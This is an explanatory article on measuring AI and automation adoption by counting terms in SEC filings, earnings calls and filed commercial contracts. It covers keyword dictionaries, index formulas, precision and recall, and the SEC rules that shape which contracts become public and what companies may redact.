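# Measuring AI and automation adoption from the text of corporate contracts and filings

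## From using a technology to words in a public document

Economists, investors and government statisticians want to know how many companies use artificial intelligence (AI) and other kinds of automation, and how fast that number is growing. Nobody keeps a register of these companies, so one common workaround is to count words in documents that companies must make public. In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, and attach some of their commercial contracts. A researcher can search these documents for terms such as "machine learning" or "robotics" and turn the matches into a number, called a word-based index, for each document, company, industry or year. The fixed list of search terms is called the dictionary.

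The index measures how much companies write about a technology, though, rather than how much they use it. A company can use a technology for years without mentioning it in a public document, and another can write two pages about AI in its annual report without using any. A rise in the index therefore always has at least two possible explanations. More companies may be using the technology, or companies may be writing more about it without using it more. Most of the effort in measuring adoption from text goes into telling these explanations apart.

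### Why count words when one could ask

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, rates the survey the best source for the share of US businesses that use AI.

The Bureau's survey is less useful for questions about the past or about a particular company. The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, so the survey has nothing on 2015. It draws a new sample every year and sends each business only four or five questionnaires in that time, too few to follow a business from installing a system to finding out whether the system pays. According to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Bureau publishes results for the nation, states, sectors, size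 classes and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. It does not publish results for named businesses, and it keeps the underlying answers confidential. About one business in ten responded during the latest round of detailed AI questions. In November 2025 the Bureau also changed the main question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in "any of its business functions", which created a break in a series barely two years old. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, criticizes federal surveys more broadly because they often ask only for a yes or a no, are inconsistent, and do not connect a firm's AI use to what happens to its workers.

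Each filing carries a company's name and a date, and anyone can download it from EDGAR, the SEC's online database, whose electronic records go back to the 1990s. A researcher can compare a company's words in 2019 with its words in 2024, and with its profits, share price and headcount in both years. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, did this for 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025 (the S&P 500 is a stock-market list of about 500 such companies). *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) covers 6,934 listed companies.

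Yu and colleagues also give a legal reason. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in filings, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify an annual report's accuracy, so a company has more to lose from a false sentence there than from one in a brochure. This argument applies better to false statements than to vague ones, and it gives little assurance that companies will mention the technology they use. A company may not omit material information if the omission would make its report misleading, but most software is not nearly important enough for that rule to apply. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, also says that its staff reviews filings but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy.

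Filings cover only public companies, which are mostly large. According to Allen, businesses with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 percent of US firms and employ about 27 percent of the workforce, while firms with 250 or more workers make up under 1 percent and employ 56 percent. An index built on filings therefore cannot substitute for a national adoption rate, because it can miss nearly every US firm, though the firms it covers may employ a good part of the workforce.

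### What it means to adopt a technology

Adoption means a company's use of a technology in its operations or products, as distinct from its statements about the technology. Buying a licence, funding a project or announcing a plan does not count as adoption until someone uses the technology.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, criticizes studies for describing firms as adopting AI, using it, investing in it or innovating with it, often interchangeably, and rarely stating which of these their data record. In his example, the consulting firm KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone and applied it in 2025 to KPMG's own 200,000 pages of records on past software migrations. KPMG trained no new model, yet no competitor can buy the result, because it depends on that archive. Castellacci places such cases between adoption and innovation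 and calls them co-invention, a term from Bresnahan and Greenstein's 1996 work on business computing. A count of AI users would include KPMG as an adopter, but a researcher working from patents would probably find nothing there, and one working from spending data would see an ordinary purchase. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that this problem is general. Datasets differ in whether they capture invention or use, and realized activity or investors' beliefs, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same economy.

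Use also comes in degrees. The lowest is any use, where somebody in the company uses the technology for work, even if only to tidy up emails. Production use is a higher degree, where the technology does part of the regular work of making or delivering what the company sells. With deep integration, several parts of the business depend on the technology, and the company would have to reorganize without it.

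The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how much AI use counts as adoption, and several thresholds are defensible. Castellacci cites a survey in which 7 percent of US firms use AI to produce goods or services and 17 percent use it in any business function. Rates measured from text vary in the same way. Yu and colleagues had a language model grade each company's annual report from 1 (no evidence of current adoption) to 5 (AI is core to strategy and financial performance). For 2025, 11 percent of the companies got a 5, 21 percent got a 4 or a 5, and 82 percent got at least a 2, a grade that includes companies still exploring AI.

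Those grades also show how hard it is to separate how deeply a company uses AI from how it writes about it. A 4 requires explicit expectations of a financial result, such as cost savings. For 2024, the payments company Fiserv got a 3, with a passage about AI it currently uses for customer service and fraud mitigation. FedEx got a 4, with a passage about AI creating opportunities for efficiency and about tests of driverless vehicles and robotic sorters. The language model graded all of each company's AI paragraphs together, so one passage from each can't explain its grade. Still, in these passages Fiserv is the more definite user of AI, even though FedEx, which wrote about efficiency, got the higher grade.

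A company's adoption of AI can also differ from its workers' use of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census economists found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it, and firms that had adopted it but whose workers did not use it in their tasks. Castellacci would stop using the company as the unit of analysis. A firm may have many AI applications, each combining a technology, a business function and a purpose, and a question like "did they buy it or build it?" can be answered only for one application at a time.

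### The documents

The central text is Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file. SEC rules fix its topics and their order, which makes it easier to compare years. Item 1 describes the business, including its products, markets, competition and regulation, so a mention of AI there has a fair chance of being about the company's own products or operations. Item 1A lists the risk factors. The SEC notes that this section in practice focuses on the risks themselves and not on how the company deals with them, so a mention of AI there may be about a competitor, a hacker or a regulator. Item 7 is management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the year's results. Savings from new machinery might appear there if they were large enough to affect those results. The same term is therefore better evidence of use in some parts of a 10-K than in others, and an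 index that counts mentions across the whole document misses that difference.

Form 10-Q is a shorter report that companies file after each of the first three quarters. Form 8-K, the current report, covers significant events such as signing a major agreement, and the SEC requires most of these reports within four business days. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, ran a keyword search on 33,064 filings by S&P 500 companies from 2017 to 2025 and found AI passages in 39 percent of the annual reports, 16 percent of the quarterly reports and 3 percent of the current reports.

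The mix of forms therefore matters, and it may change. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report in place of three 10-Qs. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026) presents the plan as a way to get companies to go public and stay public. A company that took the option would file fewer 10-Qs, which seldom mention AI, so its average number of AI passages per filing could rise even if its use of AI had not changed.

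No SEC rule requires earnings calls, but most large public companies hold one each quarter. Executives present the results by phone or webcast and take questions from financial analysts. Commercial services sell the transcripts. Analysts choose many of the subjects, so some of the matches in a transcript are their words.

The last type of document is the contract. Companies file copies of their material contracts with the 10-K as Exhibit 10. Lawyers write these contracts to divide duties, payments and liability between two parties. Contracts usually mention a robot because one side must supply it, maintain it, pay for it or keep it away from the other's data. Such a mention is a different kind of evidence from a chief executive's remarks about robots. Only a small and unusual fraction of commercial contracts becomes public.

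### Five steps from use to an index

Measuring adoption from public documents depends on five steps. A company uses the technology, someone has a reason to write about it, a rule or a choice makes the text public, the dictionary matches a term in the text, and the researcher adds up the matches. Any of these steps can fail, so the measure can miss companies that use the technology and count companies that mention it without using it.

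Tarn Packaging, an invented company, makes cardboard boxes at nine plants and is listed in New York. In 2021 it installs cameras at two of the plants. Software trained on pictures of bad boxes picks out misprinted ones, and a mechanical arm pushes them off the line. Tarn now uses both AI and automation in production, on a small scale.

Even at the first step, the company doesn't know about all of its own use of AI. In 2023 some of Tarn's sales staff start drafting quotations with a chatbot on their private accounts. Head office is unaware of this, so the annual report can't mention it. Allen reports that early workplace surveys found a good deal of this "shadow AI", though he doubts that it still explains much of the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms.

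The company also needs a reason to mention the technology. The cameras save Tarn $600,000 a year on $2 billion in sales, so the drafters properly leave them out of the 10-K. In 2024 Tarn's lawyers add a risk factor saying that competitors may adopt AI faster and that new AI regulation may raise costs. The report now mentions AI, but not because of the cameras. Everest, a real insurer, is a similar case. In the passage that Yu and colleagues quote from its 2024 report, AI appears only as something that may prompt costly cybersecurity rules, and the company got a 1.

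Publication is the third step. Tarn's engineers write a careful evaluation of the cameras. It is the most informative document on the subject, but it stays on an internal drive. The contract with the camera supplier is too small to file. A year later Tarn hands its whole IT department to an outside contractor. That deal is big enough to file on EDGAR as an exhibit, and one clause forbids the contractor to put Tarn's data into "any artificial intelligence system".

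Even if Tarn eventually describes the cameras in Item 1 as "vision-guided inspection", the fourth step fails if the dictionary lacks that phrase, and Tarn still looks like a company without AI. Karasan is careful to treat a filing with no matches as one in which the search found nothing, not as evidence that the company uses no AI. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of generative AI in US banks, uses a looser method. Its dictionary includes "digital transformation" as well as "Claude", "Gemini" and "Copilot", which are AI products of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A single match in a quarter's filing makes the bank an adopter for that quarter. Under this rule, Tarn would count as a user of generative AI if a director named Claude signed its annual report, or if the report described the digital transformation of its paper invoices.

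A keyword list with fewer misleading terms would still flag a lot of the wrong text. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* tested keyword retrieval against human readers and found that only 49 percent of what the keywords flagged contained a substantiated claim about the company's own AI.

The last step is adding up the matches. By 2025 Tarn mentions its cameras in the business description, again in management's discussion, and once in each of the three quarterly reports, which makes five matches for one application. A rival with AI in scheduling, purchasing and quality control at every plant describes all of it in a single sentence, for one match. An index that adds up matches scores Tarn five times as high as its rival, while one that records only whether a company has any match scores them equally. Karasan acknowledges this limit in his own data, where several passages can describe the same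 application, so his counts measure neither adoption rates nor the number of systems in use.

These failures do not seem to happen at a steady rate, so an index could misstate the trend in adoption as well as its level. In *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, unrelated acronyms and other accidental matches dominate the errors of the early years, and discussion of outside organizations and events dominates later. Such a shift can raise the index even when adoption has not changed. Suppose that the same 100 of 1,000 companies use AI in two different years. In the first year, 30 of the users and 45 of the other 900 have a match in their 10-K, so the index is 7.5 percent. By the second year, AI has become a standard topic for risk factors, and 60 of the users and 270 of the others have a match. The index rises to 33 percent, more than four times as high.

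## How words are counted and turned into an index

Researchers control only the last two steps between a company's use of AI and an index, matching terms in the text and adding up the matches. Both involve smaller choices that researchers often cover in a sentence or an appendix, but different choices can produce quite different numbers from the same filings.

### From a filing to a list of matches

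Electronic filings contain formatting code, tables of figures and page headers as well as sentences. The researcher strips out the code and decides how much of the rest to keep. Keeping the headers can affect the count. The software company C3.ai has "ai" in its name, so a search for "AI" that ignores capitalization can find a match on every page where the name appears.

The researcher then chooses a unit of text. Karasan split his filings into about 22.9 million sentences and kept each sentence with an AI term, together with its neighbours, as one passage. Others also split each 10-K by section. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks for the reporting years 2020 to 2024 and found 91 percent of the AI mentions in the business description and the risk factors. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*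 (2026) counts AI sentences only in the business description and management's discussion. For 2024, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26 percent of companies mentioned AI in the risk factors but not in the business description. A count that omits the risk factors would miss these companies unless they also mentioned AI in management's discussion.

Most programs match terms with regular expressions, which are patterns that define what text to accept. The simplest mistake is to accept parts of words. A search for "ai" then finds "retail", "claims" and "maintain", and a search for "generative" finds "degenerative disc disease". Researchers therefore require whole words, but then they have to list variants such as "robots", "robotic" and the hyphenated "machine-learning". Punctuation can also cause unintended matches. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues include "A.I" among their published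 terms. A full stop in a regular expression stands for any single character, so the pattern also accepts "API" unless the programmer marks the full stop as literal.

Even when a search matches only whole words, the words can have the wrong meaning. In a drug company's report, "AI" may mean an aromatase inhibitor, a type of breast cancer drug, and in a poultry producer's it may mean avian influenza. "ML" can mean millilitres or Merrill Lynch. A dictionary of automation terms might include "API" because it usually means an application programming interface, through which programs exchange data, but drug makers also use it for an active pharmaceutical ingredient, and oil companies use it for the American Petroleum Institute, whose scale grades crude oil. "Automatic" is harder still because it is an ordinary word. A company can report the automatic renewal of a lease, or the automatic stay that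 holds off creditors in a bankruptcy, and neither involves automation. Requiring capital letters excludes "mL" but not "AI" when it means aromatase inhibitor. A stricter rule counts an acronym only when the full phrase appears somewhere in the same document, but it misses companies that never spell it out.

The count also depends on what is treated as one match. The phrase "generative artificial intelligence (AI)" could yield one, two or three matches. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who list "generative" and "artificial intelligence" as separate entries, found over 110,000 matches in only 50,700 different sentences, so counting sentences rather than matches cuts the total by more than half.

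### Three formulas

Let c be the number of matches in a document, w the number of words in it, and N the number of documents. Three formulas are common:

- Prevalence = (number of documents with c of at least 1) ÷ N
- Intensity = 1,000 × c ÷ w, or simply the average of c per document
- Log count = ln(1 + c), where ln is the natural logarithm

Prevalence describes a group of documents. For a single document, it is just a yes or a no. The log count keeps the few companies that mention AI hundreds of times from dominating an average. It adds 1 to the number of matches before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Going from no matches to one raises the log count by 0.69, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.02.

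Suppose the dictionary contains "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning", "robot" and "robots", and three invented companies file these very short reports.

Alder: "We sell garden furniture. Robots weld the frames in Ohio."

Birch: "Competitors may adopt artificial intelligence faster than we do. New laws on AI may raise our costs, and criminals may use AI to attack our systems. We cannot predict how any of these changes will affect our business or results."

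Cedar writes, "We test machine learning to forecast demand at one warehouse. If the machine learning trial succeeds, we may extend it to other sites next year."

| Company | Words | Matches | Any match? | Matches per 1,000 words | ln(1 + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 1 | Yes | 100 | 0.69 |
| Birch | 40 | 3 | Yes | 75 | 1.39 |
| Cedar | 25 | 2 | Yes | 80 | 1.10 |

All three companies have a match, so the yes-or-no measure ranks them equally. Intensity ranks Alder first, then Cedar, then Birch, and the log count reverses that order. Alder is the only one that reports a machine in regular use, and Birch reports no machines at all, so intensity gives the sensible ranking here, but only by luck. If Alder added 30 words about its chairs, its intensity would drop to 25, the lowest of the three, even though it would still have the same robots.

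An index for an industry or a year can average the companies' intensities or pool their texts. The average of the three intensities is 85 per 1,000 words. Pooling the texts gives 6 matches in 75 words, or 80 per 1,000, because longer documents then get more weight. The types of document included matter even more. For 2023 to 2025, Karasan found 185 AI passages per 100 filings across annual, quarterly and current reports, but 843 per 100 in annual reports alone.

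Prevalence and intensity can also grow at very different rates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their 10-K rose from 13 percent for 2020 to 51 percent for 2024, nearly a fourfold increase. Among the filings that mentioned AI, the average number of AI sentences rose from 5.0 to 9.3, which is less than double. Multiplying the two gives the average over all filings, including those with no mention, which rose sevenfold, from about 0.6 sentences to 4.7. A headline figure for the growth of AI disclosure therefore depends on which measure it uses. The 700 percent in Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* is growth in prevalence, since the number of S&P 500 firms with at least one AI term rose from 55 in 2019 to 444 in 2024. The average number of terms per filing rose from about one to 19 over the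 same years.

### A plain count: Ante and Saggu's index

The simplest use of these formulas is an index that Ante and Saggu (2025) built for investors in *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement*. They wanted a rule for deciding which stocks are "AI stocks", because the funds that sell such portfolios often choose them by vague criteria. They searched the 10-Ks of 3,395 NASDAQ-listed companies and gave each company a binary score for whether it uses AI terms and another score weighted by how often it uses them. The published version dates the filings from 2010 to 2022, while the version posted in January 2025 gives 2011 to 2023. The gap may only reflect the difference between the year a report covers and the year a company files it, but anyone matching these scores to other data would need to know which year the scores use.

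The number of filings that mention AI rose from between 7 and 11 a year in 2010 to 2015 to 527 in 2022, according to *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. With one annual report per company, the 2022 figure is at least 15 percent of the sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found 19 percent for the same year using a different word list and a broader set of companies, so the level is at least plausible as a measure of mentions.

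Ante and Saggu then turned the scores into four stock indices, which differ in whether they weight companies equally or by size and in how much they discount older filings. To test the scores, they looked at share prices in the three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies that the method classed as AI stocks earned 17.25 percent more than a model of normal returns predicted, compared with 11.59 percent for the others.

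The price test shows that investors excited about AI bought shares in companies that wrote about it, which they would have done whether those companies used AI, sold it or only talked about it. *Real-deal AI or merely just a marketing ploy?*, an article from Ante's own institution, Constructor University, suggests on the basis of this test that AI references in mandatory reports may be a reliable indicator of genuine adoption, but the test can't support that. Mirova identifies the same weakness in the method, that keyword frequency does not separate substantive use from aspiration.

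### Where the dictionary comes from

The oldest way to build a dictionary is to read filings that contain an obvious phrase and note which other terms often appear nearby. In Oxford Law Blogs (2024), researchers who studied 10-Ks from 2010 to 2023 describe expanding their list this way, picking out common companion terms and two-word phrases from reports that discussed AI. They warn that a keyword search can miss references that depend on context or misidentify what a passage is about, so they had ChatGPT use the 400 words on either side of each match to classify the use of AI, for example as pricing or inventory management.

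Another way to get a list of terms is to borrow one made for another purpose. Yu and colleagues took most of their terms from a taxonomy of AI skills that economists had used to study job advertisements. They added submission keywords from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and a list of 15 common AI methods. When they checked the coverage by hand, most of the relevant paragraphs in 10-Ks contained at least one of four terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI" and "ML". The other terms added little. Employers have reason to name particular tools and methods when they advertise for an engineer, while annual reports written for shareholders mostly use the term "AI", so a skills list is likely to be more useful for job advertisements. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) studies job postings and, instead of building its own dictionary, uses labels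 from the data company Lightcast to identify postings that mention generative AI skills.

The third source of terms is word embeddings. An embedding model reads a large body of text and assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

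Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector a. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. A researcher can take seed words such as "AI", list their closest neighbours, and add the relevant ones to the dictionary.

Retraining the embedding model on each year's text shows how the vocabulary changes. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of how Twitter users accuse each other of being bots, trained models on tweets year by year, pooling 2007 to 2016 because the early years had few tweets. Embedding models give slightly different results each time they are trained, so the study trained five per period and kept only the neighbouring words that appeared in all five. The same method would work on filings, although a person would still have to prune the results, because neighbouring words appear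 in similar contexts but are not necessarily synonyms.

*DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts for studying how words change meaning, shows how much pruning that could take. In its English texts from 2011 to 2015, the nearest neighbours of "AI" were "multiplayer", "NPCs" (video game characters that no player controls), "RPG", "animations" and "FPS". By 2020 and 2021 they included "chatbots", "robotics" and "IoT", the internet of things. From 2024 they included "generative", "ChatGPT" and "LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots. Annual reports have a different vocabulary from these general texts, but a search for "AI" in a games publisher's 2013 filings would probably have found passages about computer-controlled enemies.

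A list of terms fixed in one year misses newer names for the technology when applied to later years and older names when applied to earlier ones. Bloomberg Government's ten-term list includes "ChatGPT", which no company could have written in 2019, the first year of its comparison. It omits "expert system" and "predictive analytics", which a company might well have written then. It also omits "AI" on its own, so a company that writes "artificial intelligence (AI)" once and "AI" forty times afterwards could get a single match.

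Karasan tested how much new vocabulary matters by removing "generative AI", "large language model", "foundation model" and similar terms from his list. The count for 2023 to 2025 fell only from 185 to 176 passages per 100 filings, about 5 percent. Most passages with the new terms also contain an old one, if only because "generative AI" contains "AI". Older lists therefore lose little by lacking these terms, but both of his counts miss passages that name a product without using the term "AI", as well as older descriptions of similar technology.

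Revising the word list every year can raise the index simply because the list got longer. A researcher who revises the list should apply both the old and new versions to that year's documents and report the difference between the counts.

### Similarity to research papers

Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, avoids a dictionary altogether. Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wanted to measure how much companies discuss AI research and development, and built what he calls the AIR Index from the earnings calls of 4,589 firms. For each year from 2001 to 2024 he collected the titles and abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers. A language model called a sentence transformer converts each abstract into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each response a company gives on a call. The abstracts from the three years before the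 call are averaged into one vector, P. If the call has R responses with vectors v1 to vR, the company's score for the quarter is:

AIR = [cos(v1, P) + cos(v2, P) + … + cos(vR, P)] ÷ R

Because P changes as the research advances, no one has to add "transformer" to a list in 2018. The method also picks up relevant talk that lacks the standard phrases. In early 2015, for example, the driver-assistance company Mobileye told analysts about its work with "deep learning", and Soto cites the call as part of a rise in the index at that time. Soto's comparison measure, which counts "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", would have missed that remark.

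However, the scores are hard to interpret. The average is 0.06, and half of all scores lie between 0.04 and 0.08. The highest-scoring responses that Soto lists reach 0.6 or more, but averaging over the call can hide them. For example, a call with one detailed response about a new AI system, scoring 0.68, and 19 responses about freight costs, each scoring 0.03, would score 0.0625, almost exactly the average. A call in which every response is mildly technical and scores 0.08 would rank higher.

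Similarity scores also don't show whether a company is using the technology. One of Soto's top-scoring responses came from the entertainment company Cineverse, which was offering its film library to AI developers as training data. It scored 0.612, just above a response in which Alphabet described putting large language models into Google Search. This is a smaller flaw in Soto's index, which is meant to measure research and development, than it would be in an index of adoption. Soto also selected the reference papers by their citations as of October 2024, so the set for 2013 includes papers whose importance became clear only later.

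Soto's main evidence that the index captures more than fashionable words is that companies with higher AIR scores had faster growth in Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, even after he controlled for the buzzword count. The buzzword count had no detectable relationship with this growth over the whole sample, but it had a positive, though statistically weak, relationship from 2004 to 2015. Perhaps the phrases carried some information while few companies used them and lost it once they became common.

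### Precision, recall and the measured share

Any of these methods can flag the wrong items or miss the right ones. Precision and recall are the standard measures of these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are of the kind sought, and recall is the share of all such items that the method flags.

The precision of a keyword search, meaning the share of its matches that are relevant, depends on what the researcher is looking for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read a random sample of 385 of their keyword matches and found only two that were not about artificial intelligence, a precision above 99 percent. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* reports a precision of 49 percent for keyword retrieval, but it counts only substantiated claims about a company's own AI as relevant. A keyword list that reliably finds text about AI can therefore still be poor at identifying companies that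 use it.

To see what the errors do to an index, suppose that a true share t of N companies use AI. The method flags a fraction r of the users, which is its recall, and a fraction f of the non-users, which is its false-positive rate. There are t × N users, so it correctly flags r × t × N companies. There are (1 − t) × N non-users, so it wrongly flags f × (1 − t) × N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the measured share, m:

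m = t × r + (1 − t) × f

The measured share (m) equals the true share (t) times recall (r), plus (1 − t) times the false-positive rate. Precision is t × r ÷ m.

Karasan's study supplies numbers for all of these, though for passages and not companies. He used a language model to pick out the AI passages that describe a system in actual use, then checked 1,000 passages against human annotation. The model had a recall of 56.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent. Karasan's corrected estimate of the true share is 16.5 percent, so the identity gives

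0.165 × 0.566 + 0.835 × 0.027 = 0.116

and the model did flag 11.6 percent of the passages. Since all of these figures come from the same audit, the agreement is a matter of arithmetic and not a test of the model. What it does show is the size of the distortion, with nearly a third of the true share missing.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the identity backwards:

t = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

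The false-positive rate matters most when few companies use the technology. With a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a true share of 2 percent gives a measured share of 3.2 percent, and more than half of the flagged companies are false positives. At a true share of 30 percent, the same method gives a measured share of 19.4 percent, and only 7 percent of the flagged companies are false positives. The method therefore overstates adoption in the early years and understates it later, even though its error rates stay the same.

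As long as recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f) stay constant and r is larger than f, the index moves in the same direction as true adoption, rising by r − f points for every point of growth. It can mislead when these rates change. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, the index climbed from 7.5 to 33 percent without any new adoption because recall rose from 30 to 60 percent and the false-positive rate from 5 to 30 percent. Of that 25.5-point rise, 3 points came from users who had begun to mention their AI and 22.5 from non-users.

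Researchers can easily estimate precision by reading a sample of the matches. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed items are scattered through everything the search did not flag. Karasan retrieved about 26,400 passages from 22.9 million sentences. If his list had missed as many passages as it found, someone reading unmatched sentences at random would find one in roughly every 870. He planted test sentences to confirm that the search finds the terms on the list, but he acknowledges that this does not reveal what the list leaves out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not estimate recall either. They describe their figures as probably "slightly conservative", but without an estimate of recall they have no basis for saying "slightly".

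## Which commercial contracts become public

Most of the contracts a researcher would like to search are not public. A company with thousands of suppliers may file only a few commercial contracts a year, and it chooses them under a rule that is meant for investors and does not depend on whether a contract involves technology.

### The filing rule

Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements, requires a company to file a contract if it is material, falls outside the ordinary course of business, and has not been fully performed when the company files (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to invest or vote.

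The ordinary-course condition excludes most contracts relevant to studying automation. A contract is ordinary if it is the kind that usually accompanies the company's type of business. Nearly every business licenses software, rents computing power and pays outside firms to run a help desk or payroll, so these contracts normally stay private even when they are large. Tarn's contract for inspection cameras would count as ordinary even if it were many times bigger, because box makers usually buy machinery.

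A company must still file an ordinary contract if insiders such as directors or officers are parties to it, or if it is a material lease, unless the contract is immaterial in amount or significance. Two other filing requirements for ordinary contracts can make technology contracts public.

Companies must file, among others, contracts on which their business substantially depends. The rule's examples include a continuing contract to sell most of what the company makes, a contract to buy most of the goods or services it needs, and a licence for a patent or process that the business relies on to a material extent. A start-up whose only product runs on another company's AI model would therefore probably have to file the licence, but a supermarket chain that uses the same model to answer customers' emails would not have to.

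The other test covers contracts to buy or sell property, plant or equipment for more than 15 percent of the company's fixed assets. If Tarn's plants and machinery were worth $800 million, it would have to file an order for robots only if the order exceeded $120 million. Tarn could automate its nine plants one at a time over a decade without filing any of the orders, as long as each stayed below that amount.

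Size was therefore not the only reason Tarn filed its IT outsourcing contract. Makers of cardboard boxes do not usually hand a whole department to a contractor, so Tarn's lawyers treated the deal as outside the ordinary course of business. Lawyers elsewhere could reasonably decide that outsourcing IT is now a normal part of running a company, and file nothing. The first companies to sign a new kind of technology contract may file it because it is unusual, while later ones may keep theirs private because such contracts have become routine. The number of public contracts for a technology could then fall while its use grows.

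The dependence exception can also put evidence of adoption under the supplier's name instead of the customer's. Suppose a small, listed robotics company sells most of its machines to one large carmaker. The robotics company has to file the contract, but the carmaker does not, because this is one of its thousands of purchases. The contract on EDGAR is good evidence that the carmaker uses robots, but an index that assigns each contract to its filer would count it as adoption by the robotics company.

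Companies that do not report to the SEC appear in these contracts only as counterparties of companies that do. Even among reporting companies' contracts, the filed ones are unusual. *CUAD* (2021), a collection of EDGAR contracts that law students and lawyers labelled clause by clause, describes them as more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. This helps someone studying how lawyers draft a rare clause, since EDGAR may hold hundreds of examples where a single company has one or two, but it doesn't help in estimating how common the clause is in contracts generally.

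### What companies can leave out

In March 2004 the SEC added Item 1.01 to Form 8-K, which requires companies to announce new material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. The 8-K only has to describe the agreement, and the company can file the contract itself with its next periodic report or registration statement. The SEC's *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019) recounts that the agency considered requiring companies to attach the contract to the 8-K, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that the short deadline left too little time to request confidential treatment of sensitive terms. It still encouraged companies to attach the contract where practicable. One deal can therefore appear as a summary in an 8-K, as an attachment to that 8-K, and again in the exhibit list of the next 10-Q or 10-K. A search that treats these as separate documents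 counts the same deal more than once.

The SEC's 2019 amendments made it easier for companies to redact contracts. Until April of that year, a company that wanted to hide part of a contract had to apply to the SEC, identifying the passage, citing the legal ground for withholding it, and explaining why investors did not need it. In fiscal 2018 the agency received 1,130 such requests about material contracts and granted 1,086. Since April 2019 companies can redact without applying first, but they must justify the redaction if the SEC's staff ask. They must also mark each gap with brackets and state on the contract's first page that they have left something out.

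At first, companies could leave information out of a filed contract only if it was immaterial and likely to cause competitive harm if made public. The SEC dropped the harm condition in November 2020, according to Troutman's *SEC Eliminates “Competitive Harm” Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* (2020), a law firm's note on the change. Now the information must be immaterial and of a type that the company customarily and actually keeps private. Most companies could say this of the prices and service targets in almost any supplier contract.

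Before the 2019 change, the Council of Institutional Investors and Public Citizen warned that companies would redact much more than the SEC would have approved. The SEC answered that the principles for what a company may redact were the same as before and that its staff could still check. Those principles changed about a year and a half later. Researchers can look for an increase in redactions by searching for the brackets and the first-page statement.

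The 2019 change on schedules may matter more for word counts. Since May 2019, a company has been able to omit the schedules to any exhibit unless they contain material information that isn't disclosed elsewhere. It must list the omitted schedules, briefly identify their contents, and give the SEC a copy on request.

In a typical outsourcing deal, the main agreement contains the general terms, such as liability, confidentiality, data ownership and termination, and the schedules describe the work. A statement of work lists the tasks and who or what performs them, a service-level schedule sets targets such as answering 90 percent of calls within a minute, and a pricing schedule links payment to volume or results. If a robot or software does the job, a reader is most likely to learn it from these schedules.

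Suppose that an outsourcing contract has two automation terms in its 18,000-word main agreement and 18 in its 12,000 words of schedules. The full contract has 0.67 automation terms per thousand words, but without the schedules it has 0.11, a sixth as many. A clause that forbids the contractor to put data into an AI system belongs in the main agreement and stays public, while the description of the AI system that the contractor runs may be omitted with the statement of work. An index that compares contracts from before and after May 2019 could therefore show a shift from use to restriction that comes entirely from the filing rule. A list of omitted schedules helps detect this problem. If it includes a statement of work, the absence of automation terms in the rest of the document is very weak evidence that the contractor uses no automation.

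A third 2019 amendment ended the two-year look-back for established companies. Before then, companies had to file material contracts from the previous two years even if they had been fully carried out. Now only companies new to SEC reporting must do so. The SEC called the old requirement duplicative, which is plausible because an established company would normally have filed such a contract already. The main risk for a researcher is counting listings instead of distinct contracts, because the number of listings can fall when the number of deals has not.

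### Changes that the SEC is considering

The SEC is now reviewing all of Regulation S-K. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited suggestions until April 2026 on how to avoid making companies disclose immaterial information. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, asked for a change to Item 601(b)(10), under which companies must file nearly all pay contracts and plans that cover a director or a "named executive officer", however unimportant. The association wants these to be subject to the same materiality test as other agreements.

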